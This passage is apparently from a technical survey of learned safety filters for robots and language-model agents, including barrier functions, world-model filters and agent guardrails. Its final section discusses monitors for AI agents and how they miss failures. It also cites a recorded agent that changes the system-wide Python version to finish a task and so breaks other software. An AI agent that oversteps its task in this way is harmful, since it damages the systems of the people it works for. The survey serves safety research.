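| Imitation + conservative barrier | 93.56% | 49.66 | 90.94% |
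| FISOR | 95.78% | 52.33 | 90.14% |
| Imitation + V-OCBF | 98.28% | 54.93 | 92.57% |

The fourth method follows Robey and colleagues, who prove their barrier safe when the demonstrations cover the safe region densely enough.

The car earns reward for being near a goal, but only until it crashes, so the reward column partly repeats the first column. Simple geometry suggests that, given the car's speed and turning limit, a controller could stay safe from at most about 95% of starting states, if those inside the obstacle count as unsafe. The volumes for V-OCBF, FISOR and the conservative barrier are all within about five points of this maximum.

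Most of V-OCBF's lead over the other barriers seems to come from the recursion rather than the expectile. With τ = 0.5, which averages over the recorded actions, 96.53% of episodes were safe, three points more than with the conservative barrier. That share rose to 97.72% with τ = 0.9 and 98.28% with τ = 0.99. The main table lists the 98.28% figure, although Tayal and colleagues say their main experiments used τ = 0.9. The signed margin may also have helped, because it gives the network each state's distance from the obstacle.

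A second test involved a boat in a river with two obstacles. In midstream the current is twice as fast as the boat's top speed, so the boat can't hold its position and has to steer away from the obstacles early. Passing safety values backwards in time should matter most in this kind of task. V-OCBF was safe in 97.56% of episodes, the barrier fitted to demonstrations in 88.43%, and FISOR in 85.78%.

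### Learned dynamics in training and at run time

The car's true equations are known, so Tayal and colleagues could measure what the learned model costs:

| Use of the dynamics | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics at run time only | 99.52% | 55.91 |
| Learned dynamics at run time only | 98.28% | 54.93 |
| Learned dynamics in training and at run time | 94.64% | 46.40 |

Replacing the true equations with the learned model at run time raised the share of unsafe episodes from 0.48% to 1.72%. If these averages are accurate, about 70% of V-OCBF's remaining failures come from the model rather than the barrier. With half the usual training, the model's error doubled and 2.97% of episodes were unsafe. With a quarter, the error tripled and 3.68% were unsafe.

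Using the model to train the barrier as well raised the share of unsafe episodes to 5.36%. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions for actions outside the data, which distort the training targets. That explanation fits an ordinary log better than this one, in which steering was chosen at random from the whole allowed range. The more likely cause here is that small prediction errors accumulate as the recursion passes them from state to state. At run time, an error affects only the current correction, because the filter starts again from the next measured state.

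These results all concern a car with three state variables. Larger robots are harder to model, and nobody can repeat the comparison in the same way without their true equations.

### Safety Gymnasium, and luck mistaken for skill

Tayal and colleagues also tested V-OCBF on five of Safety Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, each with a different robot. It had the fewest violations on all five, close to zero. They give exact figures for three of the robots at different values of τ, shown here as reward and cost:

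| Robot | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 565 / 0 | 640 / 0 | 792 / 0 | 735 / 0.02 |
| Half-cheetah | 100 / 0 | 181 / 0 | 680 / 0 | 583 / 0.05 |
| Hopper | 97 / 0 | 127 / 0 | 770 / 0 | 527 / 0.27 |

The choice of expectile matters far more for the hopper than it did for the car. With plain averaging, the hopper stayed safe but earned only an eighth of the reward it did at τ = 0.9. Raising τ to 0.99 lowered the reward and led to violations.

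One possible reason is a flaw in applying the expectile directly to next states. A good next state can result from a good action or from luck, and V-OCBF's loss can't tell the two apart. Suppose the cart is on an icy patch where everyone brakes in the same way. One run in ten catches some grit and ends in a state worth +1, while the other nine slide into a state worth −1. Leaving the discount and the present margin aside, an exact fit gives the icy state these values:

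| τ | V-OCBF's value | With a separate Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 0.99 | +0.83 | −0.80 |

At τ = 0.99, the expectile makes a state from which nine runs in ten fail look comfortably safe. Implicit Q-Learning and FISOR avoid this by first fitting a separate Q, which averages over chance outcomes for each action, and then taking the expectile across actions. All the runs on the ice took the same action, so the expectile is that action's average value.

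Tayal and colleagues recognise the danger and chose τ = 0.9 as a compromise. A lower τ reduces the problem but also gives less weight to genuine rescues. They did not vary the amount of noise in the data, so their experiment does not show how much luck contributed to the violations at τ = 0.99. A high expectile also favours states that the network happens to overrate, which could cause violations too.

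A run-time test added random errors of up to 20% of the range to the car's corrected steering. The share of safe episodes fell only from 98.28% to 97.94%. This shows that the finished filter tolerates some noise, but the barrier was trained on noise-free runs, in which no driver could stay safe by luck.

### State-action barriers

An ordinary barrier needs a dynamics model at run time because B scores states, and the filter has to know where each action leads before it can apply the score. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, remove the model by scoring the state and action together. With the sign flipped to match the convention used here, a function Q(s, a) is a state-action barrier for a safe set if

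- the set is not empty and contains no failures
- every state in the set has some allowed action with Q(s, a) ≥ 0
- every such action leads back into the set

The filter then picks the action closest to the proposed one from the allowed actions that satisfy Q(s, a) ≥ 0, without predicting the next state. He and colleagues prove that the undiscounted reachability score Q(s, a) is a barrier of this kind. The same Q that a switching filter compares with a threshold can therefore be used to find the smallest correction to the proposed action.

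Nakamura and colleagues use a similar rule that also limits how fast safety may fall. Their filter requires Q(s, a) to be at least α times the score of the backup's action, apart from a small allowance for errors. With α = 0.9, an action may score at most 10% below the best available score.

He and colleagues describe several ways to learn Q. One applies reinforcement learning to transitions and minimises the sum of

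[ min{ ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) } − Q(s, a) ]² − ρQ(s, a)

The first part is the undiscounted recursion, which has many solutions that are too low. The second part, which has a small positive weight ρ, steers training towards the highest solution and thus the largest safe set. Any exact solution that is nonnegative somewhere is provably still a valid barrier, so settling on a lower one only causes false alarms.

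Another method starts from an expert controller that is safe in some region, and it bounds the effect of errors. Training also learns a state score q(s) and requires the expert's action to keep at least a fraction β of that score. If the learned functions violate the requirements by at most ε, the system stays safe as long as engineers require an extra safety margin of 2ε/(1 − β) and lower the filter's threshold from 0 to −ε(1 + β)/(1 − β). In the experiment, β was 0.1 and ε was 0.083, which requires an extra margin of 0.18, and the margin used was 0.2. At β = 0.9, the same error would require a margin of 1.66. The experiment measured ε at the training samples and used a statistical argument to extend it to other states. The bound does not cover the reinforcement learning version of the method.

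That version nevertheless did best in their simulations of a car among four obstacles. They compared it with a filter that used a learned barrier and a learned dynamics model, starting from 141 states that both filters classified as safe. With a task controller that ignored the obstacles, 58.16% of runs were safe without a filter, 79.43% with the model-based filter and 100% with the state-action barrier. With a second task controller, a network trained without safety constraints, the figures were 70.92%, 79.43% and 96.45%. He and colleagues think that errors in the dynamics model and in the barrier probably added up in the model-based filter. The two filters also learned their scores by different procedures, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the dynamics model alone.

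A score learned without a model depends more on the data. A model that is linear in the action can predict the effect of hard braking from examples of coasting and gentle braking. A Q network doesn't assume this linearity, so it needs examples of hard braking or something close to it. He and colleagues trained on a million samples with states and actions drawn uniformly at random. Many of these samples violated the constraints, and the researchers acknowledge that such sampling may be unacceptable on a real machine. They also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

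On an ordinary log, their training rule would tend to overestimate safety, because the recursion takes the maximum over all actions and the second part of the loss raises scores further. Fitting Q with an expectile, as FISOR does, would remove the search over actions from training, but the filter would still need it. When a proposed action is unsafe, the filter moves to the nearest action that the network classifies as safe, so one overrated action close to the proposal is enough to stop the correction too early.

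## Robots that see through cameras: safety values learned inside a world model

Most of the barrier methods in the previous section started from a few known numbers, such as position, speed and heading, and many also needed the distance to an obstacle. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets has neither kind of input, because its cameras cannot show where the sweets lie inside the bag and nobody can write a formula for the distance to a spill.

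A latent safety filter learns replacements for both from recorded images. It uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how an action will change an internal summary of the camera images. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained the safety value and the backup policy entirely inside such a simulator, so the robot did not have to move during that stage.

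### From recorded images to a safety value

An encoder compresses the camera images and the robot's position readings into a latent state, z. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Both networks learn from recorded sequences of images and actions.

Each recorded image also needs a label that marks it as safe or as a failure. A classifier ℓ(z) learns from these labels by minimising the sum of two averages:

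- max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} over the safe images
- max{0, δ + ℓ(z)} over the failures

where δ is a small positive number. The loss is zero once every safe image scores at least δ and every failure scores at most −δ. The classifier's output serves as the safety margin, but it identifies only visible failures. A bag that is about to spill still counts as safe.

The safety value has to account for states further in the future. Training encodes a recorded image, and the transition model predicts a short sequence of future states from it, at most 25 steps long in one experiment. The discounted safety recursion from the opening section then applies to these predicted states. The backup policy learns to choose the actions with the highest safety value, so it doesn't need recorded examples of rescues.

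At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to and compares its value with a threshold.

FISOR's training never scores an unrecorded action, but this recursion searches over every action and relies on the transition model to predict the results. This can be an advantage when the log shows carts braking at many places but never at (2, 2), because the model may still predict correctly that braking there avoids the wall. But the model can also mispredict the result of an unfamiliar action, so the recursion may rate an unsafe action as safe or a safe one as unsafe.

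Nakamura and colleagues first used a simulated car with a known viable set. After training on 2,000 recordings of random steering, the image-based filter misclassified about 1.4% of doomed states as safe and 2.7% of viable states as unsafe. Its backup controller kept the car safe in 240 of 250 runs, each started from a viable state, compared with 246 for a backup trained on the car's true state. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter raised false alarms wherever only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

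### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been wrong. The world model learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm and from the task policy's own practice runs, so the test was not purely offline. In one recording, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip. The classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

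The researchers compared the filter with a critic that uses the same risk recursion as Recovery RL, over 50 starting positions:

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With the latent filter, the arm still toppled a block in 10 of the 50 runs. The risk critic's failure rate was almost as low at its stricter threshold, but only because it stopped most attempts.

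The experiment in which a real robot arm picked up a bag of Skittles used a fixed set of 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled Skittles in the other 150. People labelled the failures. The world model's latent state contained about 98,000 numbers, far too many to compute safety values on a grid.

The researchers produced a task policy that would spill by training it to imitate people lifting the bag from its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled in four, and three of those spills were of a single sweet each. A better policy, which gripped the bag in the middle, spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

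The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. With one M&M's bag, the backup took over before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects but that the transition model had no data on how they move.

### Imagined escapes

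A world model learns to produce latent states like those in its training data, so if an action leads somewhere the data do not cover, the model may still predict what looks like an ordinary, safe scene. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that has to stay out of a rectangular region. The recordings never show the car entering the region, and when the model predicts what happens if the car drives in, the car jumps to a safe position outside in the prediction.

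The same error would make the cart's safety value wrong. Suppose the log has no images of a cart that is both fast and close to the wall. From the doomed state (1, 2), the model might predict a cart at (3, 1), which can easily stop. Ignoring the discount, the recursion then gives (1, 2) a value of +0.5 instead of −0.5 and carries the error back to earlier states.

This is false optimism again, now caused by a wrong prediction of where an action leads. One action that the model wrongly predicts will lead to safety is enough to raise a state's value, and the backup policy then learns to choose that action.

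### UNISafe: counting uncertain predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, trains five or ten extra networks to predict the next latent state. They start from different random weights but learn from the same recorded transitions. Their predictions should agree where the data are plentiful, but may not elsewhere.

Each network k outputs a bell curve f_k over possible next states, and the disagreement is

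D(z, a) = H(average of the f_k) − average of the H(f_k)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and D is zero. The outcome is noisy, but the networks agree on how noisy it is. If each predicts a narrow curve in a different place, the average curve is much wider than any one of them, and D is large. For example, take two networks whose predictions lie one unit apart. With the entropy that UNISafe uses, D is 0.69 if each curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.12 if each has a standard deviation of 1.

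A threshold ε separates familiar from unfamiliar predictions. Seo and colleagues set it with conformal prediction, using recordings held back from training. In the simulated tasks, they chose ε so that in about 95% of similar recordings, at least 95% of the steps should fall below it. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the number of unfamiliar predictions that fall below ε.

UNISafe then replaces the safety margin with

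min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where u is the disagreement about the step that led to z and κ is a positive constant. The margin becomes negative when either the classifier sees a failure or the networks disagree too much. If the networks disagree about the cart's jump from (1, 2) to (3, 1), the imagined arrival at (3, 1) counts as a failure. The recursion keeps the worst margin on the path, so nothing that happens after the jump can make up for it.

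It matters that D depends on the action as well as the state, because after an imagined escape the predicted state looks normal and only the step that led there is suspicious. Seo and colleagues tested several detectors on a car whose recordings contained no failures. With a detector that judged only the predicted state, the learned safety value recognised 56% of the unsafe states. With UNISafe, it recognised 95% of them and classified 93% of the safe states correctly. Calibration also mattered, since raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%.

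In another test, the researchers started with 1,000 careful recordings that avoided every doomed state, then added different numbers of random recordings, some of which ended in crashes. The table gives each filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of safe states and the percentage of unsafe states it classifies correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Random recordings added | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
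|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

UNISafe helps most when failures are rare in the log. With 50 random recordings, the plain filter classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

### Fewer failures, more unfinished tasks

Seo and colleagues also simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings, and each filter faced 1,000 starting positions:

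| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe with a disagreement measure that includes noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Much of UNISafe's reduction in failures came with many more interventions. Its backup controlled the arm for 38% of the steps, compared with 7% for the plain filter. With a task policy trained by imitation, the plain filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%, presumably because its backup chose actions that the world model wrongly predicted would avoid failure. UNISafe lowered the rate to 15% but left 28% of the attempts unfinished.

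The researchers also used a real robot arm, which had to pull a block from a Jenga tower. The log held 480 successful recordings, 90 recordings of collapses and 150 of random movement without contact. The researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. It fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe. Each replay continued with the recorded actions regardless of what the filter did, so this test shows that UNISafe interrupts dangerous movements but doesn't show whether the arm can then finish the task.

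If the networks' predictions differ too much even for the backup's action, UNISafe treats the backup as unusable and stops the robot, and a person has to help. Stopping suits a stationary arm but may be dangerous for a drone or a fast car.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case that UNISafe misses. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement D between the networks stayed low until the car hit an obstacle. This is expected because every network had learned how the car moved before the change, and D depends only on the action and the latent state, which did not reflect the new speed.

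Such an error shows up only when the robot compares its predictions with what happens next. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, make a comparison of this kind. Their method, ACoFi, leaves the learned value alone and adjusts the threshold at which the backup takes over. After each step, the next camera image gives the actual latent state z′. ACoFi puts V(z′) into the discounted recursion to compute R, the target that Q(z, a) should have matched. If Q was higher than R, the filter was too optimistic by Q − R. ACoFi keeps a list of these overestimates, counting any underestimate as zero, and takes a high quantile q of the list. The next task action goes ahead only if

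Q(z, a) ≥ q + γv + (1 − γ)ℓ(z)

where v is the lowest safety value that the engineer will accept. If Q is too high by no more than q, this rule ensures that V(z′) is at least v. A frequency target controls which quantile ACoFi uses. With a target of 20%, overestimates larger than q should occur on about a fifth of the steps in the long run.

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a driving task from Safety Gymnasium with camera images as input. With a fixed threshold, the car spent 140 of 1,000 steps in states with a negative value. With ACoFi, it spent between 20 and 54, depending on the target. The car reached 5.92 goals per run without a filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold, and between 0.80 and 1.32 with ACoFi.

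These counts come from the learned value V, not from collisions. They show that the car stayed where V is positive, but they are wrong if V is wrong.

The same dependence can keep ACoFi from detecting errors at run time, because Q and R both rely on a value learned in the same world model. Suppose an imagined escape has given the doomed state (1, 2) a value of +0.5, which is also the correct value of (2, 2). The cart coasts from (4, 2) on a wet floor and slides to (1, 2) instead of the predicted (2, 2). Ignoring the discount, Q and R are both 0.5, so the overestimate is zero and the threshold does not change, even though the camera image clearly differs from the predicted one. In Cao and Bansal's slippery region, ACoFi's measured error also stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed.

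### Widening the set of possible states

Cao and Bansal measure the prediction error directly, as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the next image:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

At each step, their filter draws a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius based on the model's recent prediction errors. It searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether the backup should take over. The ball is small when the model predicts well, so the filter behaves almost like the plain one. As errors grow, the ball expands and is more likely to include a dangerous state.

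The filter sets the radius to a quantile of its past errors, so that a target share of them exceed it. Cao and Bansal aimed for errors to exceed the radius on 20% of steps. The target share falls by 0.04 after each error that exceeds the radius, which tends to widen the ball, and rises by 0.01 after each one that doesn't. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius, which matches the 20% goal. A cap on the radius, calibrated on held-back recordings, keeps the search from drifting to latent states that correspond to nothing real. The radius starts at the cap because the filter has no past errors yet.

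A theorem bounds how often the error exceeds the radius, if new runs resemble the calibration runs. With the settings used for the simulated arm, the bound is a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps in the run, and it holds for at least 95% of runs. In a 100-step run, the error could therefore exceed the radius on up to 47% of steps. The theorem gives no guarantee against crashes, because the lowest value in the ball comes from V, which may be wrong.

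The experiments give stronger support. In the slippery region, the prediction error rose immediately and the backup steered the car away in time. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 scripted recordings, 1,286 of them failures. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures of the five methods tested and a success rate similar to the others. When the researchers changed the model's time step or delayed the camera images, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures in those conditions, but it often treated the situation as unfamiliar and stalled.

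Cao and Bansal had a log of 350 successful and 150 failed throws by a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws in 480 runs. When they jerked the tomato out of the pan, their filter and UNISafe both rescued most of the throws that would have missed, while the plain filter and ACoFi rescued few. When the camera images were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the other methods. Searching for the worst state raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough to control the arm 15 times a second.

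This filter can respond only after it observes an error. If a cart first reaches the wet floor one step from the wall, the warning comes too late. UNISafe can avoid an unfamiliar region in advance, so the two methods cover different failures. *MEND* (2026) tries to repair the predictions by finding the parts of an imagined scene that look wrong and correcting them or saving them for retraining.

### When safe and unsafe states look the same inside

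Better predictions cannot recover safety-relevant information that the encoder has discarded. An encoder trained to predict its own next output may fail to encode a small obstacle that never moves. Two scenes, one with the obstacle in the robot's path and one without, then share a latent state, and any filter that reads only this state and the action must treat them alike. Comparing predicted and observed latent states may not reveal the problem either, because both omit the obstacle.

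A filter that must rarely accept a dangerous action will then reject the safe scene as well. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this conservatism from labelled transitions. Real latent states almost never match exactly, so the paper groups similar states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous transition.

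Suppose a log has 100 safe transitions, and 60 of them lie in such mixed cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every mixed cell to avoid accepting anything dangerous, so it refuses at least 60% of the safe transitions. It refuses exactly 60% if it accepts every cell that contains only safe transitions. The overlap is therefore the lowest possible refusal rate on safe transitions for this kind of filter. The overlap depends on the size of the cells, and a filter that can make different decisions within a cell may refuse fewer safe transitions.

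Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways to use safety labels in training. The first trains a classifier with the labels on top of a finished world model. The second includes the labels in the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and uses the labels to train a separate encoder that only the filter uses.

Their test was a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with 3,000 recordings of random pushes. A block stood in a different place in each recording, visible in the camera images but absent from the ball's position and speed readings. The backup was a brake. The researchers set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions:

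| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model's own training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. The separate encoder cut the collision rate to about 7%. The other two designs cut it further, to 4% and 1%, largely because they stopped the ball so often.

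The filter in the first row met its 2% target over all hazards but missed 15% of those caused by the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the reason with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The classifier on the finished world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The separate encoder's filter got both scenes right in 86% of the pairs, and the jointly trained filter did so in 10%.

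Lost information does not explain the whole difference. The researchers also trained the same small classifier on the simulator's true state, which contains everything the classifier needs, including the block's position. It refused 26% of the safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The separate encoder apparently also puts the information in a form that a small network can use more easily. The comparison covers one maze and one type of world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs, so a jointly trained model with more weight on the labels might do better.

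### Choosing the constraint at run time

Each of these filters learns a single definition of failure, so changing it requires new labels and a new safety value. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure with an image after training. A small network maps latent states so that similar failures lie close together, and the safety margin measures how different the current state is from the user's image. During training, AnySafe picks random recorded images as the constraint, so a single value function and backup controller learn to avoid the situation shown in any of them. A calibrated threshold sets how close the robot may come to the specified failure.

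On a simulated car, AnySafe's balanced accuracy over 50 constraint images was 94.2%. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle scored 96.5% on that obstacle. Without the extra network, AnySafe's accuracy fell to 75.5%, because similarity between raw latent states did not reliably indicate similarity between failures. A real arm sweeping sweets across a table could avoid a region shown in an image, including one between the regions that three fixed filters had been trained for.

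The extra network needs detailed labels, such as the positions of the sweets in 300 recordings, and it cannot restore information that the world model's encoder has discarded. Agrawal and colleagues also limit the method to constraint images that the world model has seen in training. A user can therefore use an image to protect the robot from a known kind of failure in a new place, but not from a kind that is missing from the log.

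## Language-model agents: recovering instead of refusing

A latent safety filter needs an internal summary of the world, which can come from text instead of camera images. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a filter, ReGuard, for language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and reads the result. ReGuard learned by trial and error in simulators, so it shows what a guardrail that helps the agent recover can do, but not whether recorded runs are enough to train one. Several 2026 papers train guardrails on recorded runs, but most of those guardrails can only stop the agent.

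### State, action and failure in text

The agent never observes the true state of the world. ReGuard's latent state, z, is the language model's encoding of recent text and actions. An action is a string of tokens (word fragments the model produces one at a time) that something outside the model turns into a change in the world.

Failure and the safety margin depend on the world, not on the wording. "Steer left" is harmless as text, but it causes a crash if there is an obstacle on the left. Pandya and colleagues used three simulated tasks:

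| | Driving | Shopping | Driving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text observed | Position, heading, obstacles, road edges | Structure of the cart's web page | Same as driving |
| Action | A letter for right, straight or left | The number of an item to click | A sentence to the driver |
| Failure | Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road | Cart total above $50 | Same as driving |
| Margin | Distance to the nearest obstacle or edge | Budget minus cart total | Same as driving |

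In the shopping task, the cart can start over budget, so a run can count as a failure only if the total is over budget at checkout. Otherwise, a run that started over budget would fail before the agent did anything.

### Why blocking can fail

Most guardrails for language models block outputs they classify as unsafe. Suppose the cart from the opening section is at (4, 3) and the agent commands it to coast. If a guardrail blocks the command and sends nothing in its place, the cart coasts anyway. It reaches (1, 3), where even full braking cannot keep it from hitting the wall. A recovering guardrail would replace the command to coast with a command to brake at (4, 3).

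Blocking an agent's action is safe when the situation stays the same until the agent acts, as with an unsent payment. A moving car keeps moving after a command is blocked, so it needs another command.

When Q(z, a) is zero or negative for a proposed action, ReGuard's backup policy acts instead. The same filter can protect different agents because it needs only their proposed actions, not their weights.

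### Training in a simulator

ReGuard starts from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, and trains a small set of added weights. It treats the model's raw token scores, which normally determine how likely each token is, as values of Q. Training repeats four steps:

1. The simulator describes the current situation in text.
2. The model chooses the tokens with the highest Q, or random ones. The share of random choices starts at 95% and falls to 5%.
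3. The simulator carries out the completed action and returns a new description and the new margin, ℓ(s′).
4. The result goes into a buffer of recent experience, from which training draws small batches to update Q.

The update moves Q(z, a) towards

(1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

with γ = 0.99. This is the discounted safety recursion, with the margin measured after the action. Only the token that ends a reply moves the world forward, so the earlier tokens in a reply carry no discount. For driving, the recursion also includes the distance to the goal, so an exact undiscounted score is positive only if the car can reach the goal without failing on the way.

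The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and searching all of them for the highest Q would tend to produce gibberish. ReGuard therefore searches only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the original model's probability. This keeps the text sensible, but it can exclude tokens that would lead to a recovery if the original model assigns them low probability.

During training, the simulator supplies every transition and calculates the margin from the true state, but at run time ReGuard needs only text. The agent keeps adding new transitions to the buffer of recorded ones, so ReGuard's training is not offline learning. In the experiment, Pandya and colleagues trained only a competing monitor on a fixed data set, of 200,000 labelled decisions. They did not test training ReGuard on a fixed log, which would require a margin at every recorded step and a replacement, such as the expectile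 loss, for the search over unrecorded actions.

### Driving: a good score with a weaker fallback

The simulated car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles and takes a steering command every half second. In the first test, each controller drove the whole way. The privileged controller had the same kind of training as ReGuard, but learned from the car's true state. The last two columns show monitoring errors. A missed failure is an action the monitor allows even though the controller's own fallback then fails. A false alarm is an action the monitor rejects even though the best fallback could still recover.

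| Controller | Success | Failure | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 44% | 1% |
| Single-reply training, privileged labels | 81.9% | 16.2% | – | – |
| Single-reply training, language-model labels | 44.4% | 55.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 8% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 3% |

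The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no training on this task, so their rows say little about current models.

ReGuard rarely raises false alarms, but it passed 44% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover. Pandya and colleagues conclude that its value function overestimates the fallback's ability. The score agrees closely with the privileged controller's score, so it seems to describe what a very good controller could do rather than what the installed fallback does. The cart had the same problem when its score was based on full braking but its backup used only half. Checking the fallback with the same Q would not reveal the mismatch, because the two share their errors.

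The single-reply controllers learned from a reward for each reply, with no recursion over later steps. Their success rate was 44.4% when the reward was another language model's prediction of future safety, and 81.9%, higher than ReGuard's, when it was based on agreement with the privileged controller. The privileged controller's answers already reflect later consequences, so a controller can learn from them one reply at a time. Without those answers, it has to learn about later consequences through the recursion.

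A second test used the guardrails as filters for three open language models of different sizes. It compared the guardrails with a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, retrained to predict whether the next step would be a failure. The retrained classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unfiltered models.

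Adding a single-reply recovery policy to this monitor barely helped, even when that policy had learned from privileged labels, because the alarms came too late. For example, a next-step monitor lets the cart coast at (4, 3) because (1, 3) is not yet a collision. It raises the alarm at (1, 3), when no recovery policy can prevent a collision. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

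### Shopping and spoken advice

In the shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without extra training. Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters met it for five, four and five carts, respectively. ReGuard beat the best Llama models by only two carts, and a short program that removed the five most expensive items would do as well as any agent could.

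In the advice task, another language model played the human driver. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action from the privileged controller, so the test measured only whether ReGuard could persuade the driver. One simulated driver had no special instructions. The other did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent, and ReGuard's prompt described this behavior.

When drivers received advice at every step, using ReGuard instead of the original Llama model raised the ordinary driver's success rate from 82.4% to 84.9% and the stubborn driver's from 42.9% to 53.3%. The failure rate fell from 16.6% to 15.1% for the ordinary driver and from 56.7% to 46.5% for the stubborn driver.

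When ReGuard gave advice only if it scored the driver's intended action low, it intervened on 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the stubborn one. Compared with no advice, success rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with the ordinary driver and from 26.4% to 41.6% with the stubborn one. Much of this gain may come from the correct answer in the prompt. The margin also measures only where the car ends up, so training does not discourage exaggerated warnings that make the driver comply.

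### Labels from recorded agent runs

The distance to an obstacle can be measured, but people can disagree about whether an office or coding task has gone wrong. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets one project running by changing the computer's system-wide Python version, which breaks other software on the machine. This run would count as a success in a log that records only whether the task succeeded.

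Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use labels for individual steps, which a language model proposed and two people reviewed. Their guardrail first learns to predict how a recorded run continues, then learns one score for immediate harm and another for approaching harm. If harm follows k steps after an action, the target for the second score is

exp( −(k − 1)/ρ )

where ρ controls how quickly the warning fades. Beyond a fixed number of steps, the target is zero. *StopLoss* (2026), which predicts task failure rather than harm, instead labels every part of a failed run as a reason to stop.

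Both kinds of label depend on what the recorded agent did next. If an agent copies a confidential file into a work folder and later publishes it, copying gets a high risk score even if the agent could easily have kept the file private. These scores resemble the behaviour value V^β and do not show whether a better policy could still recover. FASP's labels have the same weakness. DreamGuard also does not generate a safer action.

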